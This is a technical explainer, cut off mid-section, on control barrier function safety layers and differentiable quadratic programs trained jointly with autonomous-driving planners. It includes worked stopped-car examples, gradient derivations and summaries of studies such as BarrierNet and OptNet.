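# Differentiable safety layers trained jointly with driving planners

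## What a safety layer does beneath a driving planner

A safety layer is a small optimisation problem at the output of a learned driving system. It takes the control that a neural network proposes and returns the nearest control that satisfies a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. Engineers can attach it to a trained network, or build it into the network and train the two together. The mathematics comes from control theory, and cars were among its first uses. Ames, Xu and colleagues demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017). Researchers have since applied it to drones, walking robots and small racing cars.

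The planner, the network above the safety layer, maps observations (camera images, laser scans, the positions of nearby vehicles) to a control, such as a speed and a steering angle, or to a short trajectory. Its output is the proposal, which many papers call the "nominal" or "reference" control. The executed control is what the car does after the safety layer acts, and the correction is the difference between the proposal and the executed control. If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, the correction is zero.

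Planners need a safety layer because training alone does not guarantee safe driving. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained planners for simulated road traffic with penalties for collisions and for short times to collision. Without a safety layer, those planners still had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the map they had trained on, and 1.27 on an unfamiliar map.

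### Staying inside a safe set

Control theory expresses "the car stays safe" as a statement about sets. The state x consists of the positions, speeds and headings of the car and its surroundings. A chosen function h(x) is positive when the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. In this literature, "safe" formally means that this set is forward invariant, so a car that starts inside it stays inside it at all later times.

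Suppose a car is approaching a stopped car d metres ahead and must stay at least 5 m away from it, so h = d − 5. To keep the arithmetic short, the planner in this example controls the speed v directly.

To say which speeds are safe, one needs a model of how the control moves the state. The usual assumption is control-affine dynamics:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the control, ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the motion that doesn't depend on the control, and g(x) is the effect of the control, which enters linearly. In the stopped-car case, the control is the car's speed v, and the gap d shrinks at that speed, ḋ = −v, so f is zero and g is −1.

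How fast may h fall? A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s concerns only the edge of the set: h must not decrease there. Some later methods imposed the same rule everywhere inside the set, which is far too strict, since it would forbid the car to close the gap at all, even from 200 m away. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this history and set out the condition now in use, which in its most common form reads:

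ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

If some available control satisfies this inequality at every state, h is a control barrier function (CBF) with gain γ. The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero, but a constant multiple is the usual choice. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks with h and reaches zero at the edge. If h always falls at the maximum permitted rate, it decays like e^(−γt), approaching zero without reaching it. If sensor noise or a modelling error pushes the state outside the set, h becomes negative, so the right-hand side becomes positive and the inequality forces h back up.

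For the stopped car, ḣ = −v, and the inequality becomes a speed cap:

v ≤ γ (d − 5)

At a gap of 25 m and a gain of 0.5 per second, the speed cap is 10 m/s. The safety layer leaves a proposed speed of 9 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 15 m/s to 10 m/s. The cap falls to 5 m/s at a gap of 15 m and to 1 m/s at 7 m.

### What the gain decides

The gain sets how late the car may slow down. Suppose the planner proposes 15 m/s all the way in:

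| Gain (per second) | Speed cap at a 25 m gap | Gap at which the cap first cuts 15 m/s | Braking needed at that moment to follow the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 m/s | 65 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 10 m/s | 35 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 20 m/s | 20 m | 15 m/s² |

With a low gain the car slows early and gently. With a gain of 1 it holds its speed until late and then has to brake at one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary tyres cannot deliver. The simple example hides this problem because it lets the speed change instantly. Xu and colleagues allow their simulated vehicles 6 m/s² of braking. At that rate a car needs 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s, so it must start to brake at a gap of 23.75 m, nearly 4 m before a cap with gain 1 has any effect. They also use a stopped vehicle ahead to describe the general problem: a condition that covers only the next step can be met with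 mild braking at one moment and violated at the next even under full braking.

The remedy is to include the stopping distance in the barrier. Ames and colleagues did so in 2017, after their first cruise controller exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration. Their second controller, whose barrier accounts for braking of at most a quarter of gravity, braked earlier and stayed within the limit. Xu and colleagues compute the margin along a simulated emergency stop, from the present until every vehicle has stopped. In both methods, a valid h depends on the brakes as well as the road geometry.

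A racing experiment illustrates how the gain affects speed and safety. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, put a learned driver on simulated F1TENTH tracks, a benchmark for small autonomous race cars. Their gain is the fraction of the margin that the car may use up in one time step. Without a filter, the driver crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With a filter, it never crashed at a gain of either 0.08 or 0.55, and the higher gain cut the lap time from 31.4 to 30.4 s. They then made the track slippery without adjusting the filter, and the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the high gain and in none with the low gain. The choice of gain is therefore about speed and comfort when the filter's model of the car is right, but a low gain also leaves room for error when the model is wrong, though nothing guarantees that the room is enough.

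Speed was also a convenient control because it appears in the first derivative of h. The relative degree is the number of times h must be differentiated before the control appears, and in the stopped-car example with speed as the control, it is one. If the planner commands acceleration a, the first derivative is still −v, and a appears only in the second. The relative degree is then two, and the plain inequality no longer constrains the control. High-order CBFs solve this by stacking the condition. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction: it defines ψ = ḣ + γ₁h and requires ψ to satisfy a barrier inequality of its own, ψ̇ ≥ −γ₂ψ. In the stopped-car example, this gives a ≤ γ₁γ₂(d − 5) − (γ₁ + γ₂)v. With both gains at 0.5, a gap of 25 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the car must brake at 5 m/s² or harder.

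### The nearest allowed control

The inequality marks out a set of allowed controls, and something still has to pick one. The standard answer is to change the proposal as little as possible:

minimise ½‖u − u_proposal‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

This is a quadratic program (QP), which minimizes a quadratic cost under linear constraints. The constraints are linear in u because the dynamics are control-affine. That assumption matters in practice because it yields a problem that a computer can solve at every control step. If the proposal satisfies the constraints, the QP returns it unchanged. Otherwise, at least one constraint is active, meaning it holds with equality at the solution and so determines the executed control. In the stopped-car case, the QP returns the smaller of the proposal and the cap.

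With two or more controls, the designer has to define "nearest." A car about to run off the road can steer away or slow down, so they choose weights that set how much steering counts as equal to a given amount of braking. Two filters with the same barrier but different weights will correct the same proposal differently.

The safety layer's guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, start from the fact that safety constraints and actuator limits can conflict, which leaves the quadratic program with no solution. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs a correct optimiser, fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

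### Where the constraint sits during training

Planners learn in two main ways. In imitation learning, the planner trains on examples from a human or algorithmic expert and adjusts its weights until its output matches what the expert did in the same situation. In the basic version, it gets no feedback on where its own output would have led. In reinforcement learning, the planner acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward over time. No one supplies the right control, so the planner must find good ones by trial and error.

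Training relies on gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would affect the objective. An engineer can put a quadratic program (QP) between the planner and the wheels in three ways, which differ in when the QP is present and whether gradients pass through it. The term "safety filter" covers a QP outside the network with no gradient through it, while a "safety layer" is inside the network during training.

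The simplest arrangement is a filter added after training. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, built one that keeps a car between road boundaries of any shape. They cover the car with three circles and use each circle's distances to the left and right boundaries as two barriers. The controls are acceleration and steering rate, so the barriers have relative degree two. Their weights penalise a change in acceleration thirty times as heavily as a change in steering rate, so the filter tends to adjust the steering rather than the acceleration.

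To test the filter, they deliberately chose an undertrained planner that reinforcement learning had not yet taught to stay on the road. They ran it in simulation on four maps: a small-scale vehicle laboratory, a German highway interchange, an urban intersection and an artificial intersection with winding lanes. Over five 30-second runs on each map, the planner without the filter averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions with the road boundaries. With the filter, it had none on any map. A full computation cycle took less than 25 milliseconds.

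The result is clean, but the problem was narrow. There was no other traffic, the boundaries did not move, and the simulated cars were 16 cm long with 40 m/s² of braking available, so there was little risk of braking too late. Xu and colleagues caution that a sudden narrowing of the road could leave the QP without a solution, especially under tight control limits. The planner also did not improve. Its proposals would still have put the car off the road if the filter had not corrected them. According to the 2026 paper from the same group, a filter alone leaves the planner unchanged, and a planner that relies on one keeps proposing unsafe controls.

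A second option is to run the filter during training but keep it outside the network. The planner proposes a control, the filter corrects it, the simulator executes the corrected control, and the reward reflects what the car did. No gradient passes through the QP, and the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "safe environment" reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. One advantage is that the learning algorithm needs no change. Xu and colleagues (2026) use this approach to adapt planners to new maps without collisions during the adaptation. Their training records store the planner's proposal, while the simulator executes the filtered control.

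The remaining arrangement makes the QP a differentiable layer at the end of the planner's network, so the gradient of the training objective passes back through the QP to the weights that produced the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues call the reinforcement-learning version "safe policy" learning. In BarrierNet, the imitation-learning version, Xiao and colleagues train the network, including the QP, to match the controls of an existing controller, and they also learn the gains from the training data. They contrast this with earlier work that used a differentiable QP only as a fixed filter with no trainable parameters.

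When a car with a safety layer stops in time, its motion doesn't show whether the planner has learned the constraint or the layer is enforcing it. Suppose the car is 25 m from a stopped car and travelling at 10 m/s, with the gain at 0.5. The planner may have proposed 10 m/s, or it may have proposed 15 or 40 and the QP reduced it to 10. The car moves identically in each case and is equally safe, as long as the QP stays in place and its model holds. In *CBF-RL*, a study of simulated navigation and a humanoid robot, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy behind a filter "may never internalize the constraint". Training through the layer might lead the planner to propose 10 unaided, but it could equally leave the planner at 15, because the QP kept that proposal from causing harm.

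## How gradients pass through a quadratic program

A planner that proposes 15 m/s will learn to propose 10 m/s only if a gradient favoring the lower speed passes back through the quadratic program (QP). Software can differentiate an ordinary network layer term by term because the layer is an explicit formula, such as a matrix multiplication. The solution to a QP usually has no explicit formula, so a solver finds it by iterating. Differentiating every iteration makes the network much larger, and the solver's branching steps can block the derivative altogether.

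In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) differentiated the equations that any solution to the quadratic program must satisfy, so the gradients don't depend on the steps the solver took. They did not study safety, but tested the layer on signal denoising and on 4×4 Sudoku, where it learned most of the rules from solved puzzles.

### From optimality conditions to gradients

A safety QP with controls u has the general form:

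minimise ½uᵀQu + qᵀu, subject to Gu ≤ c

Expanding the nearest-control objective ½‖u − u_proposal‖² gives a quadratic program in which Q is the identity matrix and q is −u_proposal. Each row of G, together with the matching entry of c, defines one constraint. For the stopped car, u is the speed v, G is 1, and c is the speed cap γ(d − 5).

In the forward pass the solver returns the control u and a multiplier λ for each constraint, which measures how hard that constraint pushes on the solution. Together they satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of a convex QP and nowhere else:

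Qu + q + Gᵀλ = 0

λᵢ(Gu − c)ᵢ = 0 for every constraint i

Gu ≤ c and λ ≥ 0

In the first line, the gradient of the distance to the proposal cancels the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers. Under the second, each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero. With a gap of 25 m, a gain of 0.5 and a proposal p of 15 m/s, the solution is v = 10 m/s and λ = 15 − 10 = 5.

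If the proposal or the cap now changes slightly, v and λ must shift so that both equations still hold. Differentiating the equations gives the size of the shift, a step that rests on the implicit function theorem:

dv − dp + dλ = 0

λ(dv − dc) + (v − c)dλ = 0

When the cap is active, v − c is zero and the second equation reduces to dv = dc, so the executed speed changes one for one with the cap and does not respond to changes in the proposal. When the cap is inactive, λ is zero, so dλ must be zero and dv = dp.

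Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients, doesn't need the full table of these derivatives. It needs only their product with the gradient of the loss ℓ. Amos and Kolter obtain that product from a single linear system, with one unknown per control and one per constraint:

Q d_u + Gᵀ D(λ) d_λ = ∂ℓ/∂u

G d_u + D(Gu − c) d_λ = 0

D(·) places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. The gradient with respect to q is −d_u, and the gradient with respect to c is the entrywise product of λ and d_λ. Since q is minus the proposal, the gradient with respect to the proposal is d_u. The solver has already factorised essentially the same matrix while solving the program, so the backward pass adds almost no computation.

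In BarrierNet, Xiao and colleagues reuse this backward pass and apply the chain rule once more, from c to the gain, because c depends on the gain. The barrier and the vehicle's dynamics determine G, so training does not change it.

### The stopped car with an expert at 12 m/s

Suppose the planner is learning by imitation, and the expert drove at 12 m/s in this situation. The loss is half the squared error, ½(v − 12)². The executed speed is 10, so the gradient of the loss on it is 10 − 12 = −2, and the linear system becomes:

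d_v + 5d_λ = −2

d_v + 0 × d_λ = 0

The second line gives d_v = 0, and the first then gives d_λ = −0.4. The gradient on the proposal is therefore 0. The gradient on the cap is 5 × (−0.4) = −2. Each unit of gain raises the cap by d − 5 = 20 m/s, so the gradient on the gain is −2 × 20 = −40.

| Proposal | Executed speed | Multiplier | Gradient on the proposal | Gradient on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
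| 9 m/s | 9 m/s | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 5 | 0 | −40 |
| 40 m/s | 10 m/s | 30 | 0 | −40 |

The gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the gain. With a step size of 0.001, the gain goes from 0.5 to 0.54, then to 0.564, and settles at 0.6, where the cap equals the expert's 12 m/s. The proposal stays at 15 m/s. Had the expert driven at 8 m/s, the gradient on the gain would have been +40, and training would have lowered the gain to 0.4, again without changing the proposal. The layer would then have learned the expert's caution, but the planner would still propose 15 m/s. If the designer fixes the gain, the planner learns nothing from this example. This is one effect of action aliasing, in which the layer maps many unsafe proposals to one executed control.

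With a proposal of 9 m/s, the cap is inactive, so the whole loss gradient of −3 reaches the proposal and none reaches the gain. Training raises the proposal until it passes 10 m/s. The cap then becomes active, and the gradient reaches the gain instead of the proposal.

These figures describe one training example, but a real planner uses the same weights in many situations. In BarrierNet, the same network can also output both the proposal and the gain. When it does, the −40 gradient changes weights that also affect the proposal, but any resulting change in the proposal is a side effect, because the proposal receives no error signal of its own.

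A second control lets part of the gradient through. Suppose the car can also move sideways, away from the obstacle, at speed s, and that each 1 m/s of sideways movement raises the cap by 0.5 m/s, so that v − 0.5s ≤ 10. The planner proposes 15 m/s forwards and none sideways, and the nearest allowed control is 11 forwards and 2 sideways. The derivative of this projection is a matrix:

J = I − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G

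Here G contains only the active constraints. Arrizabalaga, Tracy and Manchester (2026) use this formula as the exact answer for checking solvers in *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision*. The formula keeps the part of the loss gradient parallel to the edge of the allowed set and removes the part perpendicular to it. If the expert drove at 13 forwards and 2 sideways, the loss gradient is (−2, 0), and J turns it into (−0.4, −0.8). Training then raises both proposed speeds, the sideways one twice as much. The planner learns from this correction, but only how to move along the constraint. When there are as many independent active constraints as controls, J is zero and no gradient passes through the layer.

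### When no control satisfies the constraints

All of this assumes the QP has a solution. Suppose the planner commands acceleration, both gains of the high-order barrier are 0.5, and the brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s². The stopped car comes into view at a gap of 35 m while the planner's car is travelling at 15 m/s. The barrier inequality then requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which exceeds the brakes' limit, so the QP is infeasible. Steady braking at 3.75 m/s² would still stop the car 5 m short of the obstacle, but the barrier requires a different braking profile.

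Learning the gains doesn't fix this. If training raises both gains to 0.6, the barrier still allows a speed of 15 m/s at a gap of 30 m, where it requires braking at 9 m/s². The training loss compared speeds and had no term for braking.

An infeasible QP stalls training as well as driving. As Tracy and Manchester (2024), in *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method*, point out, a good solver can certify that no solution exists, but the certificate supplies no gradient that would make the next problem feasible. They propose an "elastic" QP, which always has a solution:

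minimise ½uᵀQu + qᵀu + ρᵀt, subject to Gu − c ≤ t and t ≥ 0

The slack variable t is the amount by which the control violates each constraint, and ρ is the penalty per unit of violation. Tracy and Manchester exploit the structure of the enlarged problem to limit the extra solve time to 5–20%. If the designer softens the barrier but keeps the brake limit hard, the car in the example brakes at its full 6 m/s² and the slack is 1.5.

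Whenever the slack is positive, the barrier inequality fails, and the theorem guaranteeing that the car stays inside the safe set no longer applies. That is tolerable when no control satisfies the inequality anyway, but if ρ is too low, the layer violates constraints it could have met. In the original example, with speed as the control, a proposal of 15 m/s and ρ = 3, the elastic QP returns 12 m/s, which is 2 m/s over the cap. This output matches the expert's, so the loss is zero and training does not correct the violation.

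To enforce the cap, ρ must be at least as large as the multiplier, which in this example equals the correction. A proposal of 15 needs a ρ of at least 5, and a proposal of 40 needs at least 30. A soft layer with a fixed ρ therefore enforces the cap only for proposals that exceed it by no more than ρ. For larger proposals, the output exceeds the cap and the gradient with respect to the proposal is no longer zero, so a loss that rewards speed will push the proposal higher.

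### Corners, rounding errors and solve time

Amos and Kolter prove that, when Q is positive definite, the solution has an ordinary derivative for almost all values of the QP's parameters. The exceptions are the corners where a constraint switches on. The stopped-car example has one corner, at a proposed speed of exactly 10 m/s, where the derivative drops from 1 to 0. Tracy and Manchester report that optimisers get stuck near such corners. To round them off, they propose solving the QP accurately for the forward pass, then replacing the condition λ(c − v) = 0 with λ(c − v) = κ, for a small positive κ, and computing the gradient at the solution of this relaxed problem.

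In the stopped-car example, the derivative of the executed speed with respect to the proposal becomes:

½(1 − (p − c)/√((p − c)² + 4κ))

At the rounded corner, the derivative of the executed speed with respect to the proposal is one half. At a proposal of 15 with κ = 1, it is 0.036, so a gradient of about −0.07 now reaches the proposal. With κ = 0.001, a value that Arrizabalaga and colleagues use when training a safety filter, the gradient is −0.00008. Rounding the corner therefore helps when the proposal is near the cap but has almost no effect when it is well above the cap. Because the executed speed is below the expert's 12, the small remaining gradient also makes training raise the proposal slightly from 15, further from the expert's speed.

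Rounding errors cause a different kind of failure. Near the solution, the standard linear system contains the ratio of each constraint's remaining margin to its multiplier, which goes to zero for active constraints and to infinity for inactive ones. Double precision is usually accurate enough to handle this, but machine-learning hardware is fastest in single precision. Arrizabalaga and colleagues tested a standard solver in single precision on random projection problems with more than five variables, and it returned "not a number" half the time. They instead express each constraint's margin and multiplier through one shared variable, which keeps the changing entries of the matrix between 0 and 1. Their method never failed in the same comparison.

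They then trained a BarrierNet-type safety filter for groups of simulated robots moving in a plane among three obstacles. With seven robots, the QP has 14 variables and 70 constraints. The standard method in single precision failed with more than one robot. The new method trained as stably as double precision and fit batches twice as large in memory. In unfamiliar obstacle layouts with seven robots, neither the new method nor the double-precision solvers had any safety violations, while a network without the QP often collided.

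The time needed to solve a QP grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at somewhat under 1,000 dimensions, and much lower for real-time use. Training requires solving a separate QP for every example in a batch, so they wrote a solver that solves the whole batch at once on a GPU. It solved 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in 0.18 s, compared with 4.7 s for the commercial solver Gurobi. The QP for a car with two controls and a few dozen constraints is far smaller.

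### Closed-form projection and its history

With a single constraint, and no separate limits on the control, no solver is needed. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) notes that the QP of a basic CBF filter has an explicit solution. For a constraint gᵀu ≤ c, it is:

u = u_proposal − g max(0, gᵀu_proposal − c)/‖g‖²

Ordinary software can differentiate this formula, and the result matches the KKT calculation, including the zero gradient on the stopped car's proposal. The projection itself causes the zero, so it doesn't depend on how the gradient is computed.

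Two papers from 2018 brought such layers into reinforcement learning. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal and colleagues learned a linear model of how an action changes a safety signal and corrected each action with a closed-form projection, assuming that at most one constraint is active at a time. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana dropped that assumption in *OptLayer* by placing a full QP after the network, and used it to keep an industrial robot arm clear of obstacles. Later work has mostly changed where the constraints come from or replaced the projection.

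### Gauge maps

A gauge map rescales a fixed box to fill the allowed set exactly, rather than moving unsafe proposals to the boundary. In *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) limit each network output w to between −1 and 1. They solve a linear program to find the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the allowed set. The map then stretches the box outwards from that centre to the edges of the set.

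For the stopped car, if the allowed speeds run from 0 to 10 m/s, the centre is 5 and the map is v = 5 + 5w, so an output of 0.6 means 8 m/s. Every output gives a different speed, so the map avoids action aliasing. At w = 0.9, the gradient on the output is (9.5 − 12) × 5 = −12.5, whereas the projection gave a gradient of zero. The drawback is that the output is now a position within the allowed range, which can't be converted to a speed without the layer. The method also needs the range to have nonzero width, and for the stopped car the width shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set.

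Yang and colleagues compared the gauge map with a differentiable QP in two simulations. In one, a car with a desired speed of 30 m/s follows another travelling at 16 m/s, and in the other, two aircraft must avoid each other. They trained the controllers to minimise an objective over short simulated trajectories, with no expert to copy, and tested each on five starting states. The table includes model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving a larger optimisation problem at every step.

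| Controller | Cruise control: cost | Cruise control: solve time | Aircraft: cost | Aircraft: solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone (unsafe in both) | 640.3 | 0.04 s | 712.0 | 0.06 s |
| Same network, QP filter added afterwards | 818.2 | 0.36 s | 2557.6 | 1.28 s |
| Trained through a differentiable QP | 258.3 | 0.35 s | 1900.7 | 1.30 s |
| Trained through a gauge map | 270.9 | 0.28 s | 2157.8 | 0.74 s |
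| Model predictive control | 269.3 | 3.11 s | 1346.8 | 44.1 s |

Both trained layers did much better than the filter added after training, and the QP had slightly lower costs than the gauge map. The gauge map took about a quarter less time to train, at 8.3 s per pass through the cruise-control data compared with 11.0 s for the QP. The network alone took 0.03 s. Five starting states are too few to rank the two layers, but both beat the added filter by a factor of three in cruise control.

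### Newton projection of whole paths

A CBF layer corrects one control at a time. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) describes a layer that corrects a whole path. The network outputs a list of waypoints, and the constraints limit the path's curvature, the spacing of the waypoints and the distance from obstacles to three circles that cover the car. These constraints are not linear, so a single QP cannot enforce them.

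The network also outputs a slack value s for each constraint, which turns the inequality g ≤ 0 into the equation g + s² = 0. This slack doesn't allow the constraint to be violated, because s² can't be negative. The layer linearises the equations, takes the smallest step that solves the linear version, and repeats until the largest error is below 0.001 or it has taken 50 steps. Gradients pass back through every step. OptNet avoids this unrolling, but it is practical here because each step is an explicit matrix formula.

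On 20,000 simulated scenes with eight stationary obstacles each, 88.75% of the paths reached the goal without a collision. The same network trained with penalties and no projection had a success rate of 55.22%. When a simple controller drove the paths in CARLA, a driving simulator, the success rates fell to 80.40% and 41.70%. Planning took 94 ms on a small onboard computer. Hybrid A*, a classical search method, succeeded in 98.80% of the scenes but took 12 s on a desktop processor.

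The layer corrects paths strongly but does not guarantee that they satisfy the constraints, because it can reach its step limit first. Doubling the limit to 100 raised the success rate only to 89.84%. The layer also needs a roughly feasible starting path, so Wang and colleagues first train the network for 400 passes with penalties alone, then for 40 with the projection and an extra penalty on the size of the correction.

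### Constraints from a backup controller

The QP at 35 m was infeasible because the barrier ruled out a stop that the brakes could have made. A backup controller addresses this problem. At each moment, the layer simulates the backup taking over and allows only controls that leave the backup able to keep the vehicle safe. In the stopped-car example, the backup could brake at 6 m/s² until the vehicle stops. If the simulated stop ends short of the safety margin, the QP has a solution, because the backup's control satisfies the constraints.

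PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), also learns the backup controller. It starts from a small set of states in which a simple controller is provably safe. In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains a backup to reach that set quickly without leaving the safe region. The learned backup doesn't need to be verified in advance because the simulation checks it from each state. In the second phase, the task policy is trained with the resulting QP as its last layer. The constraints remain linear in the current control, but there are many, one for each simulated moment and each safety condition. A quadrotor with four controls and one height limit has 110 constraints.

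Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL in simulation on tasks whose reference path leaves the safe region. A simple vehicle model had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane centre while following a curve that swings out to 2.5 m. Over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, it never left the safe region, and its typical sideways tracking error was 0.53 m, compared with 0.97 m with a hand-designed backup. A quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top lies above a 3 m ceiling. It was also always safe, and the learned backup cut the position error from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. Each decision took 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor on a data-centre graphics processor. The proof requires an accurate, deterministic model of the dynamics, and the method has not yet been tried on hardware.

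Removing the layer from the trained quadrotor policy, which was rewarded for following a path through the ceiling, made every episode unsafe. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse.

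## BarrierNet and constraints whose strictness is learned

A designer who sets the gain by hand must pick a single value for all roads, and a value that suits ice makes the car needlessly slow on dry asphalt. In BarrierNet, the network outputs the gain, so the gain can change with each camera image, and training adjusts it together with the proposal. Xiao and colleagues first demonstrated the layer on merging traffic and on robots moving in two and three dimensions. Xiao, Wang and colleagues then built it into a network that drives a car from camera images (*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2022).

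### The barrier sequence and the learned cost

Let z be the observation, such as the current camera image. The layer starts from the barrier function h and builds one further function for each derivative needed before the control appears:

ψ₀ = h

ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ(z) αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, m

Here m is the relative degree, each αᵢ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, and each pᵢ(z) is a positive number that the network computes from the observation. If each αᵢ returns its argument unchanged, p₁ and p₂ are the gains γ₁ and γ₂ of the high-order barrier, which can now vary. The control appears only in ψₘ, so the constraint in the quadratic program (QP) is ψₘ ≥ 0. Training could also adjust exponents inside the α functions, but Xiao and colleagues warn that this may make the system less stable, because the constraint is more sensitive to a power than to a coefficient.

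For the stopped car, with acceleration a as the control, the constraint works out as:

a ≤ (p₁p₂ + ṗ₁)(d − 5) − (p₁ + p₂)v

The new term ṗ₁ appears when we differentiate ψ₁ because p₁ now changes over time. At a gap of 25 m, a speed of 10 m/s and both gains at 0.5, the car must brake at 5 m/s² if the gains are constant. If p₁ is falling by 0.1 per second, perhaps because the camera has just detected snow, the car must brake at 7 m/s². A layer that ignores ṗ₁ still brakes at 5 m/s², so the speed cap p₁(d − 5) drops faster than the car slows down.

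Xiao and colleagues require each pᵢ to be continuously differentiable for the barrier to be valid. *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) omits the derivatives of the observation from the constraint for a successor of BarrierNet. An implementation that also omits them loses the exact guarantee whenever p₁ falls while the constraint is active.

The network also learns the cost of the QP:

minimise ½uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu, subject to ψₘ ≥ 0 for every constraint and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

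Without constraints the minimum is −H⁻¹F, which is the planner's proposal. H must be positive definite, and it determines which safe control counts as nearest when the proposal is unsafe. For the car that can also move sideways, equal weights turned a proposal of 15 m/s forwards into 11 m/s forwards and 2 m/s sideways. If the network cuts the sideways weight to a quarter, the result is 12.5 m/s forwards and 5 m/s sideways. If it quadruples that weight instead, the result is about 10.3 m/s forwards and 0.6 m/s sideways. All three controls satisfy the same constraint, so a learned H determines whether the car mostly brakes or mostly swerves.

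The designer sets the barrier function h, the dynamics f and g, and the control limits. The network can't change these, and it can't output a negative gain. In the stopped-car example, it can change how late the car slows down, but the margin stays at 5 m.

The training data may not determine the gains uniquely. Suppose an expert at a gap of 25 m and a speed of 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s². The gains p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 reproduce this braking exactly, and so do p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 2. At a gap of 45 m and the same speed, the first pair forbids the car to accelerate, while the second allows up to 15 m/s². Xiao and colleagues plotted the gains of two trained BarrierNets as the car passed an obstacle. In both networks the gains shifted near the obstacle and recovered afterwards, but their profiles differed between the networks.

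### What the guarantee requires

BarrierNet's safety guarantee comes from the theorem for high-order barriers. If ψ₀ to ψₘ₋₁ are all nonnegative at the start, and a Lipschitz continuous control satisfies ψₘ ≥ 0 at every later moment, then h never becomes negative. (Lipschitz continuity rules out sudden jumps in the control.) The proof does not use the proposal, so an untrained network with random weights gets the same guarantee as a trained one, as long as its gains are positive and smooth and the QP has a solution.

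The theorem requires ψ₁, as well as h, to be nonnegative at the start. A car 25 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s has h = 20, but with p₁ = 0.5 it has ψ₁ = −5, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With p₁ = 0.75, ψ₁ is zero and the theorem applies. Because the network outputs p₁, it determines which starting states count as safe.

The dynamics must be known and control-affine, but real cars do not fit this assumption well. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle with saturating tyre forces, a limited steering rate and a lag in motor response. The paper treats the control as part of the state and has the QP choose a term in the control's rate of change. This term enters the dynamics linearly even when the original control does not.

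The QP becomes harder to keep feasible as constraints accumulate. In *PoSafeNet*, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) retested BarrierNet on a simulated planar robot that had to pass three circular obstacles under noise. The QP remained feasible throughout only 44 of 100 runs, or 83 with slack variables.

The theorem also assumes that the control updates continuously, whereas a computer holds each control until the next step. Suppose the stopped-car layer sets the speed ten times a second and the car follows the cap. Each step multiplies h by 1 − 0.1γ, so any gain above 10 takes the car past the margin in a single step. The constraint pᵢ > 0 allows a network to learn such a gain, though no one would choose it by hand.

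Finally, the state used in h, f and g must be correct. Xiao and colleagues list this requirement among the limitations of ABNet and of barrier-based learning generally, because it is hard to estimate the state accurately from images. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) rules out a strict guarantee for its layer partly for the same reason.

### The 2022 driving study

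In the 2022 study, the car saw the road only through a forward-facing camera, so the system had to work without a correct state. Xiao and colleagues started from about two hours of real driving, recorded in different seasons, weather and light. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds new scenes from recorded drives, to place the car and a parked vehicle in new positions. The expert was a nonlinear model predictive controller that planned 20 steps ahead and had access to the true positions. The training set had around 400,000 images.

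After the network's convolutional and recurrent layers, some neurons estimate where the car and the obstacle are, and others estimate the car's speed and steering angle. The time derivatives of speed and steering angle are the proposed acceleration and steering rate. The safety layer then returns the acceleration and steering rate that the car executes.

For obstacles, the barrier covers the parked vehicle with a disc of radius r:

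h = Δs² + (y − y_obs)² − r²

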